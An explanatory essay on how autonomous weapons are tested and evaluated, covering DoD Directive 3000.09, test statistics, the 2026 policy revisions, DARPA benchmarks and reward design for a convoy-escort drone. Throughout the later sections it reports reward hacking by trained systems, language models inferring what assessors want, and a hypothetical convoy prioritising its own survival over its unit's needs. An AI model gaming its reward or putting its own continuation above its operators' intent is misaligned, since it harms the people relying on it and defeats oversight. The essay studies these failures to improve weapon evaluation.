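Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Finally, it must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

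The requirement about adversaries addresses a weakness of the truck count in Laos. The directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, so a weapon that fires at a wreck with a burning fuel can in it has failed, even though the US Air Force might have recorded a kill. But testers have to think of the countermeasures themselves, and a real enemy has more time and a stronger motive to find new ones.

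The second requirement makes commander's intent part of the evaluation criterion. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Time and area limits are easy to check, but the rest of the intent is harder. If a commander wants to stop a convoy before it reaches a village, a weapon could stay within its time and area limits and still hit the convoy inside the village. A tester can mark that as a failure only if someone has recorded what the commander wanted.

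A rule that a weapon must stop or request help when it reaches its limits is a modest substitute for a subordinate's initiative. The company commander at the ruined bridge could look for a ford, but the weapon would stop or request help. Stopping is usually safer than improvising, but it can be dangerous, for example when a gun is defending a ship against missiles. The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached its limits and, if it needs to request help, has a working radio link.

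### Which weapons get extra review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, when commanders also have the most reason to rush the tests.

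Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, as long as an operator supervises them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. Their software may find, track and prioritise potential targets and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

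The definition does not specify how carefully the operator must check each target. A system that proposes hundreds of targets to a person who approves each in 20 seconds could count as semi-autonomous, even though the software does most of the choosing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

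### What evaluators measure

The directive's testing rules cover all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it governs, including those exempt from senior review. Evaluators assess reliability, effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions, and look for unexpected behaviour. They also check whether the weapon resists cyberattack and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the first operational tests, they must test later changes to make sure critical safety features have not got worse. A weapon that acquires a new operating state, such as a new search mode, needs further tests in that state. This rule could be harder to apply to a retrained classifier, because retraining can change which objects the weapon mistakes for tanks without adding a new mode.

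The directive sets no pass mark. It requires a standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and the risk must fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under the directive, minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target. This is sensible, because a weapon could avoid hitting civilians by never firing. But someone must then decide how many missed targets to accept in order to avoid hitting one wrong target, much as the Army researchers had to set a penalty for lost units.

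Several offices share that decision. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), head of the Pentagon's independent testing office, oversees standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. The service that wants the weapon carries out much of the testing and monitoring. Smaller programmes outside DOT&E's oversight must follow the same rules but receive less outside checking.

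### How many tests are enough?

Serious mistakes should be rare, and a rare mistake is hard to rule out by testing. If a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability p, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent engagements is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

A weapon that completes 100 engagements without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 engagements without a mistake, or about 4,700 if the weapon makes one. Few programmes can afford that many live trials.

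The directive encourages modelling and simulation for testing software changes, and a simulator can run thousands of engagements overnight. But it would have to represent civilians, weather and enemy deception accurately. The Army's agent drove tanks over impassable ground because of a fault in its simulator, and a similar fault could let a weapon pass a test. The calculation also assumes that the test engagements resemble those in the war. Three thousand successes against uncamouflaged tanks are little evidence of how a weapon would perform against tanks under netting. As with the sampled accuracy of Lavender's list, the result also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake.

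### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, partly to keep up with advances in AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update was meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

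In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision accelerated fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing could lower the standard even if the written criteria stayed the same. For example, a programme with time for only 300 test engagements can't rule out an error rate of just under 1 per cent, even if the weapon makes no errors in them.

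Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would also specify test criteria and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are likely to be more common than accidents. If a weapon locks on to 20 ambulances for each one it hits, investigators can find the fault long before they have enough accidents to study.

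The bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon proposed that year to cut the office's budget by two thirds. In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. A legal duty to test does not ensure that the office has the staff to do it, since Congress had also written the Civilian Protection Center into law and the center still lost most of its staff.

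NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely.

### Can a test score judgement?

DARPA has two programmes that try to measure more than whether a system completes its task. One of them, ASIMOV, began in 2024 and develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. It does not build weapons. One contractor, CoVar, set out to represent scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and to give each scenario an "ethical challenge rating".

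Rating missions by difficulty could prevent a misleading comparison. Suppose weapon A passes 99 per cent of easy missions and 50 per cent of hard ones, while weapon B passes 95 and 80 per cent. If testers give A 90 easy missions and 10 hard ones, it passes about 94 per cent overall. If they give B 50 of each, it passes about 88 per cent and looks worse, although it would be much safer in a crowded town. However, a developer whose weapon did badly would have a reason to argue that its missions should be rated harder, so someone else should assign the ratings.

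The other programme, In the Moment, began in 2022 with medical triage, where experienced people often disagree about whom to treat first and testers have no agreed set of correct answers. Its researchers describe decision-makers by attributes, such as how much weight they give to fairness. They then measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a particular person and study whether a close match makes people more willing to delegate decisions to the algorithm.

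In a 2024 paper, Brian Hu and colleagues assembled 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes and showed that prompts alone could steer openly available language models towards a chosen attribute. This is encouraging for giving a machine a commander's priorities in words, but choosing between written options is much easier than acting on uncertain sensor data.

A test that rewards a system for matching trusted people also rewards it for sharing their faults, as does the Israeli army's goal for the Gospel. A targeting system aligned with an officer who accepts 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant would score well if it accepted them too. The method is more useful for revealing differences between decision-makers before a mission than for deciding which of them is right.

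### Trials that shape what companies build

Evaluation criteria also influence weapons through procurement. In December 2025 the Pentagon set out a four-phase competition for cheap attack drones as part of its Drone Dominance programme. Military operators fly and evaluate the companies' drones, and the best performers receive orders. Under the original plan, the number of suppliers would fall from 12 to 5 over the four phases, the order would rise from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would drop from $5,000 to $2,300. The first trials took place at Fort Benning, in Georgia, in early 2026.

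It is good that soldiers fly the drones, because a company can't win with a machine that only its own experts can handle. The competition is not limited to autonomous weapons, but it shows how strongly a test can affect design. For example, a $300 sensor that helps a drone break off an attack when a civilian appears would take up 13 per cent of the budget for a $2,300 drone. If the trial includes no civilians, the sensor does not improve the drone's result, and a company that fits it may lose to one that spends the money on range. Testers could change that by adding people who are not targets to some runs and disqualifying drones that hit them.

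The Pentagon has since planned a larger organisation for such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach its first operating capability by October 2027. Officials set out its mission in a memo of 30 November 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which usually means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them.

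The cost exchange matters in a long war because a force that fires million-dollar missiles at cheap drones may run out first. But the ratio is easy to misread. If five $2,300 drones hit what looks like a $3 million tank, the exchange appears to be about 260 to 1 in the attacker's favour. If the tank was a $10,000 decoy, the attacker spent $11,500, more than the target was worth. Even a real tank might have been parked where it threatened nobody. The command would therefore need good battle damage assessment (establishing what an attack did to its target) before using the ratio to compare units or suppliers.

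### Writing the commander's wishes down beforehand

A weapon may act too fast for anyone to supervise, or so slowly that its operators stop paying attention, and one person can't follow every weapon in a swarm. To address these problems, the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes an advance control directive in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). It is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment patients want if they become unable to decide.

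Commanders would prepare a directive by working with the system in development, simulation, exercises and trials. In simulation, engineers would slow down a fast system so that people could work through each decision, and speed up a slow one. Commanders would need to be confident that the system could identify legitimate targets before they authorised a set of future actions. They would make that decision with expert advice and without time pressure, and would remain responsible for the actions. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the weapon's behaviour with what the directive allowed.

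The proposal would give testers the record of the commander's intentions that they need under Directive 3000.09. It would also make it harder to loosen a limit quietly during a campaign. Israeli officers said that the army in Gaza lowered the threshold for targets on days when it was short of them. A signed directive with a fixed threshold would at least have left a record of who changed the threshold and when.

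Devitt leaves the specific legal requirements, prohibitions and limits to whoever writes each directive. She also accepts that a written contract may not explain unexpected emergent behaviour, and that it is still an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. In the medical comparison, doctors and relatives can work out what a patient would have wanted when an advance care directive doesn't fit the patient's condition. A weapon out of radio contact cannot consult anyone, so its directive needs a safe default for cases the commander did not foresee.

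Devitt gives the example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself but hands over to remote operators when necessary, for instance to avoid a collision. Handing over works well for a slow boat with a radio link, but much less well for a missile, when there are only seconds to decide.

### Should rules govern control or outcomes?

Much of the debate over autonomous weapons concerns whether a person must approve each attack. In a 2018 study, CNA calls this focus too narrow because people also make mistakes when approving attacks. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties. CNA wants states to concentrate on preventing attacks on the wrong people and to spread human control across the whole process, from intelligence and planning to the final decision.

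It supports this with early results from self-driving cars. One study found that they were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad human drivers. By analogy, a weapon could comply with every rule its programmers gave it and still kill people whom a more cautious design would have spared. The figure is unreliable because drivers of ordinary cars often don't report minor crashes, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.

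CNA also recommends starting in places where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence, and moving to harder ones later. This is prudent, but it makes it harder to compare autonomous weapons with others by how often they hit the wrong target, as CNA also recommends. Autonomous weapons used mainly at sea would probably have a better record than soldiers in a city even if they were worse at recognising civilians. States would have to compare them in similar places and missions. CNA argues that if the autonomous weapon still made fewer mistakes, using it might count as a feasible precaution, which the law of war requires.

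Autonomous weapons need controls before use, even if their outcomes are measured afterwards. An error rate becomes known only after people have died, and only if someone identifies the dead correctly. Limits on time, area and targets can reduce the damage from a weapon whose error rate is still unknown.

### Uses the Red Cross wants to prohibit

According to Devitt's summary, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them, however well they score in tests. It also wants to ban those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would need effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and switch them off in time.

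The disagreement with CNA is partly about ethics. The objection that machines make mistakes when choosing human targets weakens as the machines improve, but even a perfect test result would not answer the objection that a machine should not decide whom to kill. A practical argument for the ban is that attacks on people require the hardest judgements, such as whether a man with a rifle is surrendering or whether a farmer is carrying a tool or a weapon. The strongest argument against the ban is that it could rule out a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

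American rules already distinguish people from equipment, but less strictly. Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive weapons from senior review only if they attack equipment. Autonomous weapons that use lethal force against people need the review, but senior officials may approve them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. The Senate committee's draft includes one absolute prohibition, on using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

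States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. According to the Harvard clinic, by 2023 the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Israel and several other military powers had consistently resisted calls to negotiate binding rules. That year the UN secretary-general urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and countries in the talks later gave their expert group until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that a growing number of states and campaign groups were calling for regulation or a ban.

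The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a text. Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate a treaty outside the talks, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s, but the countries investing most in autonomous weapons might not join.

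## Which lessons carry over from soldiers to machines

Most of the evidence that bad measures distort fighting comes from people, who respond to a measure because they want something for themselves, such as a medal or leave. Some of that evidence may not apply to autonomous weapons, which have no such motives.

### Going home when the war is over

American soldiers in the Second World War and in Vietnam mostly wanted to get home alive. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, writes that a soldier in the Second World War went home when his side won, so refusing to attack delayed his return. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour of duty ended, usually after a year, whether or not anyone had won. Kerr adds that commanders in Vietnam were far more likely to send a mutineer to rest than to punish him. In his view, obedience probably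 made sense for the soldier in the Second World War even if he was not patriotic, but often did not for the soldier in Vietnam.

Kerr admits that he is oversimplifying, and he does not test whether fixed tours caused the indiscipline in Vietnam. A shared goal is also a weak motive in a large army. The US Army had more than eight million soldiers by the end of the Second World War, so one man's courage could easily get him killed while hardly shortening the war. Loyalty and discipline must have accounted for much of soldiers' willingness to fight.

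Fixed tours were also meant to spread the danger more fairly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two conflicting goals, and that a reward that seems foolish can be a sensible compromise between them.

### A measure that informs and motivates

*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) turns Kerr's contrast into a mathematical model. A commander cannot see directly whether an operation is succeeding, so she relies on a measure, which may also motivate her subordinate. The subordinate works hard in any case, so her only concern is what he works towards. One type of subordinate shares her aim and ignores the measure, while the other maximises it.

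In the example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and only the subordinate knows which. A direct attack is better against a weak enemy, and an indirect one against a strong enemy. The commander will end the war only when she is sure the result is worth at least 10.

| Enemy | Attack | Value to the commander | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
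| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A subordinate who maximises measure A always chooses the right attack. But the measure then always reads 1, so the commander cannot tell a result worth 20 from one worth 5, and she fights on after she has won. Measure B reads 1 when the enemy is weak and 2 when he is strong, so she knows which she faces, but the subordinate always chooses the wrong attack. Measure C is a compromise that produces the right attack on a weak enemy, and a reading of 2 proves that the attack succeeded.

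If the subordinate shares the commander's aim, measure B does no harm. He chooses the right attack anyway, and the reading (0 or 1) still shows her which enemy he faced. The best measure therefore depends on μ, the probability that he shares her aim. She should divide her resources so that

value of slightly more information = (1 − μ) × value of slightly better incentives

where the last term is what better incentives are worth if he maximises the measure. When μ is 1, spending on incentives is a waste. If he does maximise the measure but she is not sure of it, she spends too much on information and too little on incentives.

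She will also be too optimistic. Suppose that measure B reads 1. If her subordinate shares her aim, he has attacked a strong enemy indirectly, which is worth 5. If he is maximising the measure, he has attacked a weak enemy indirectly, which is worth 0. When both types of subordinate and both types of enemy are equally likely, she expects a value of 2.5, but the true value is 0 if he is maximising the measure. Blanken and Lepore prove a more general version of this result and use it to explain why the body count made American leaders too optimistic in Vietnam, but their model leaves out false reporting, which was a large part of that problem.

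A system trained by reinforcement learning is close to the type that maximises the measure, so its developers should judge a reward function mainly by the behaviour it encourages. They can also train the system on one measure and check it with another that training never uses. Commanders can rarely do this, because soldiers soon learn what their superiors check, so the same number tends to both guide behaviour and assess it. If developers freeze the system's settings before fielding it, measuring its performance afterwards will not change its behaviour. The two measures become less separate if developers keep revising the system until it passes the check, or if the system can work out what its assessors want, as some language models in the research on reward-seeking appeared to do.

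### Careers and training

A weapon cannot hope for promotion or fear dismissal, so it has no direct counterpart to the ambition that drove officers in Colombia. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that although the designer chooses an AI system's goal, the system learns from the reward as written, and any gap between that reward and what the designer meant can put their goals in conflict. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

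Training can also search for high scores far more thoroughly than a soldier can. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but that this link breaks down as the system moves into unfamiliar territory. A short trial could therefore look reassuring when a longer training run would not. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) identifies conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily bad results. Its model assumes limited resources, so improving what the objective includes can take resources away from what it leaves out.

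Armies have some protection against this. Kerr accepts that some soldiers are patriotic without being rewarded for it, though he calls an organisation that benefits from this only a "fortunate bystander". A trained system has no such goodwill unless its developers build in something like it. However, developers who find a fault can correct the reward and retrain every copy, whereas an army cannot refight a war with better incentives.

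This difference also affects the multitask model's advice to weaken rewards that draw effort away from unmeasured work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this advice to self-driving cars, suggesting that a car may need a weaker reward for speed because consideration for other drivers is harder to reward. A soldier on a fixed wage will still do some unmeasured work, but a machine will not become considerate just because its reward for speed is smaller. Its developers must also teach it consideration, perhaps by training it to imitate careful people.

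### False reports and faulty sensors

A targeting computer has no reason to report 250 deaths that did not happen to satisfy a general. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon teaching centre in Hawaii, argues that AI can make decisions easier to trace because it can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Soldiers under stress often cannot reconstruct either.

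However, a complete record can still be wrong. A weapon fooled by a burning decoy on the Ho Chi Minh Trail would have logged it as a truck, and nobody lied when the Army's simulated tanks scored points by crossing impassable ground. An investigator who looks only for someone with a motive to lie will miss such errors. The errors can also spread further than one officer's lies, because every weapon with the same software may make the same mistake. A headquarters that adds up the weapons' reports cannot expect these errors to cancel out.

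Language models also write reports, and they can be poor judges of their own work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a remedy for this in AI agents that run for long periods. Before approving any work, an evaluator must read a record of real-world results and calculate how long they have been flat. If the flat period exceeds a set limit, the evaluator rejects work that consists only of more analysis or new wording. A military planning system could use a similar rule, as long as someone outside the system keeps the record.

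### Complex rules and changed circumstances

A soldier under fire can apply only a few rules at once, but a machine could account for thousands of protected sites, the wind and the likely fall of debris before every shot. It would also apply its rules as written, unlike the officers in Afghanistan who added their own safety margins to the limits on air strikes.

The difficulty comes when the rule no longer suits the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human mover, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in the way. The mover walks around it because she knows, without a written rule, that she could lose money, her job or her good name if she broke it. The robot knocks it over because the vase does not affect its reward. A general rule to disturb as little as possible would not solve this, because if the boxes held urgent medical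 supplies, most people would want them moved quickly even if the vase broke.

People do not always act on what they notice. In Vietnam, planners kept bombing hamlets with low grades, although the bombing strengthened the Viet Cong there. But an army has many people who might object, whereas a hundred drones running identical software are likely to miss the same thing. A rule can also go out of date as conditions change. Colijn and Podar note that new uniforms or legal definitions can make a trained classifier less accurate.

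Passing a test may not show that a machine responds to orders. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), researchers trained a program to follow 16 commands in a strategy game, with a target success rate of 80 per cent for each. By the end of training, the rates were between 75 and 100 per cent. The researchers then froze the program and compared pairs of games that were identical until the program received a command in one of them. Some commands clearly worked. After an order for heavy units, every new military unit was heavy, whereas none were without it. But the command to defend only described what the program already did. The program met the criterion for harassing the enemy in 15 of 22 trials, although the command did not make it send more forces forward.

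Testers of autonomous weapons should copy this method. If a weapon would have avoided a village even without an order, its good record there does not show that it will obey an order to avoid the next one.

The law makes people responsible for noticing such problems. As DKI APCSS explains, it requires commanders to foresee the effects of using a weapon, as far as they reasonably can, but does not require the weapon to have intentions.

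### The people around the machine

Developers, vendors and military units still have careers and budgets. Kerr describes government contracts that reward a company for spending more, because they pay its costs plus a fee. He also notes that the people who introduce a programme are often responsible for evaluating it, so they collect success stories and avoid a formal test. A company that writes a weapon's reward function, builds the simulator and designs the demonstration is in the same position.

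Units will also adapt to the machines. Waller (2026), in *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility*, imagines an autonomous convoy that takes a long, safe route because its software prioritizes its own survival. The unit waiting for it runs low on ammunition and sends a second request, which takes transport away from another mission. If superiors judge units by whether they run out of supplies, the units will hoard. Commanders who trust the convoy may also stop making backup plans.

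Rewards for soldiers can also affect how they use autonomous weapons. A unit that earns points for confirmed hits, as in Ukraine, has a reason to choose the loosest settings its orders allow, even though the weapon is not rewarded.

### Three objectives for a convoy escort

Consider an armed drone that escorts a supply convoy. The commander's intent is that the convoy arrives with its crews and any bystanders unharmed. The developers are comparing three policies:

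- **Hunt:** leave the convoy and chase hostile drones wherever they appear.
- **Fire freely:** stay close and shoot at anything that approaches.
- **Hold fire:** stay close, but do not shoot where a miss or falling debris could hit people.

The table gives invented results for 100 trips by a convoy of ten trucks.

| Policy | Hostile drones destroyed | Trucks that arrive (of 1,000) | Crew hurt | Bystanders hurt |
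|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 300 | 850 | 90 | 12 |
| Fire freely | 180 | 970 | 18 | 20 |
| Hold fire | 120 | 934 | 40 | 2 |

The ranking depends on the objective:

| Objective | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones destroyed | Hunt (300) | Fire freely (180) | Hold fire (120) |
| Trucks that arrive | Fire freely (970) | Hold fire (934) | Hunt (850) |
| Trucks that arrive, within hard constraints | Hold fire (934) | Ruled out | Ruled out |

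Scoring a convoy's escort by the number of drones it destroys favours the policy that loses the most trucks. A trip with no attacks, the best outcome for the convoy, scores zero. The enemy could also send cheap decoys to draw the escort away.

Counting the trucks that arrive is much better, and *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a similar reward function. Palmas used it to train a program to assign four guns to 50 attacking drones. The program lost points only when a drone hit a protected zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. It cut average damage to 41 per cent of the possible total, compared with 52 per cent for a set of handwritten rules. Damage was only weakly related to how much the guns fired, so a reward for firing would have been a poor substitute. But every drone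 in the simulation was hostile and there were no bystanders, so the program had no reason to learn when to hold fire.

The arrival score for the convoy has the same gap. It prefers firing freely because 36 more trucks arrive, although 18 more bystanders are hurt. It also gives full credit for a truck with a wounded driver, or one that arrives two days late. The developers could deduct w points for each injured bystander. Holding fire then wins if

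934 − 2w > 970 − 20w

or when w is more than 2. But if the drone's own camera detects only one in ten of those injuries, w has to be more than 20.

A large enough reward for arriving can outweigh any fixed penalty. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) combines a reward for reaching the destination with penalties for exposure to enemy radar, leaving the mission airspace and staying under attack too long in a single total. A drone could in principle score higher by leaving the airspace if that helped it arrive.

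The last objective for the convoy uses hard constraints instead. The drone must stay within a kilometre of the trucks and must not fire over areas that its map marks as inhabited. Investigators who work for neither the unit nor the manufacturer count the bystanders hurt, and the army withdraws any policy that hurts more than three in 100 trips. Hunting breaks the distance rule, firing freely breaks the rule on inhabited areas, and both hurt too many people. If the army relied on the drone's own camera, firing freely would stay within the injury limit, because the camera would record only two of the 20 bystanders hurt.

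This version still misses a lot. The map may not show families who are fleeing along the road. The investigators act only after people have been hurt, and a policy of firing freely would take about 20 trips to exceed the limit. Holding fire also injures 22 more crew members than firing freely, and the commander's intent includes no rule for weighing them against bystanders. If she also set a limit of 25 injured crew, none of the three policies would qualify. She would then need another route or another kind of escort, which she might not have realised from a single score.

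### Can anyone write the intent down?

Developers could keep adding conditions to the convoy objective and never finish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that business contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every case, writing them all down takes too much work, and some of what matters can't be measured. In war, the enemy also looks for anything the designers left out.

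Some of a commander's intent may not concern the individual attack. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises an essay in which David Petraeus and his co-authors argue that no algorithm can determine whether a strike serves the strategy or creates more enemies than it removes.

Greater ability could make the problem worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the paper's model, simple or random behaviour is safe because great harm takes competence. This does not hold for weapons, since a gun that fires at random can kill people. The main result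 matters less for a drone that can only fly and shoot near one road than for a system that plans a whole campaign.

Orders to people are incomplete too, but people fill the gaps with shared knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think machines will need some way to consult human norms, because it is as impossible to write every norm into a machine as it is to write a complete contract. Large language models have learned much about norms from text, and could probably warn a developer that a robot might break a vase in its path. It is harder to know whether they would act on that knowledge in combat.

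One reply is to give machines narrower tasks. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can make it useful as well as safe. Kerr accepts that simple numerical standards may work where conditions are highly predictable. The escort drone could be allowed to attack only small aircraft, and only on stretches of road without houses. Its designers would have much less to specify, but the enemy would learn to attack in the villages, so the convoy would need another defence there.

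Another reply is to keep people involved. In Zhuang's model, letting people update the objective over time can lead to better results. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on how the US military should use autonomous weapons, wants people to set the limits of each mission through certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Approving every shot is less realistic. Palmas presents his program as an adviser whose recommendations a person could approve in real time, but its fastest simulated drones fly at 30 metres a second and start roughly 100 metres from the edge of the nearest protected zone. The first of the 50 could hit in a little over three seconds. Israeli officers had little chance to catch Lavender's mistakes even with 20 seconds per name. A commander can probably do more good by using the investigators' findings to review the objective between trips.

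The army could also decide not to build the drone. NDU Press (2020) argues that if autonomous weapons are inherently wrong, the United States should work for a ban instead of developing them, but adds that nobody really knows whether they are. Colijn and Podar raise the more practical concern that testers cannot measure a danger they do not know to look for. This applies to some extent to any complicated weapon, and to soldiers. The trucks would still have to get through without the drone, so the army should compare the drone with the gunners, jammers or detours it would use instead.
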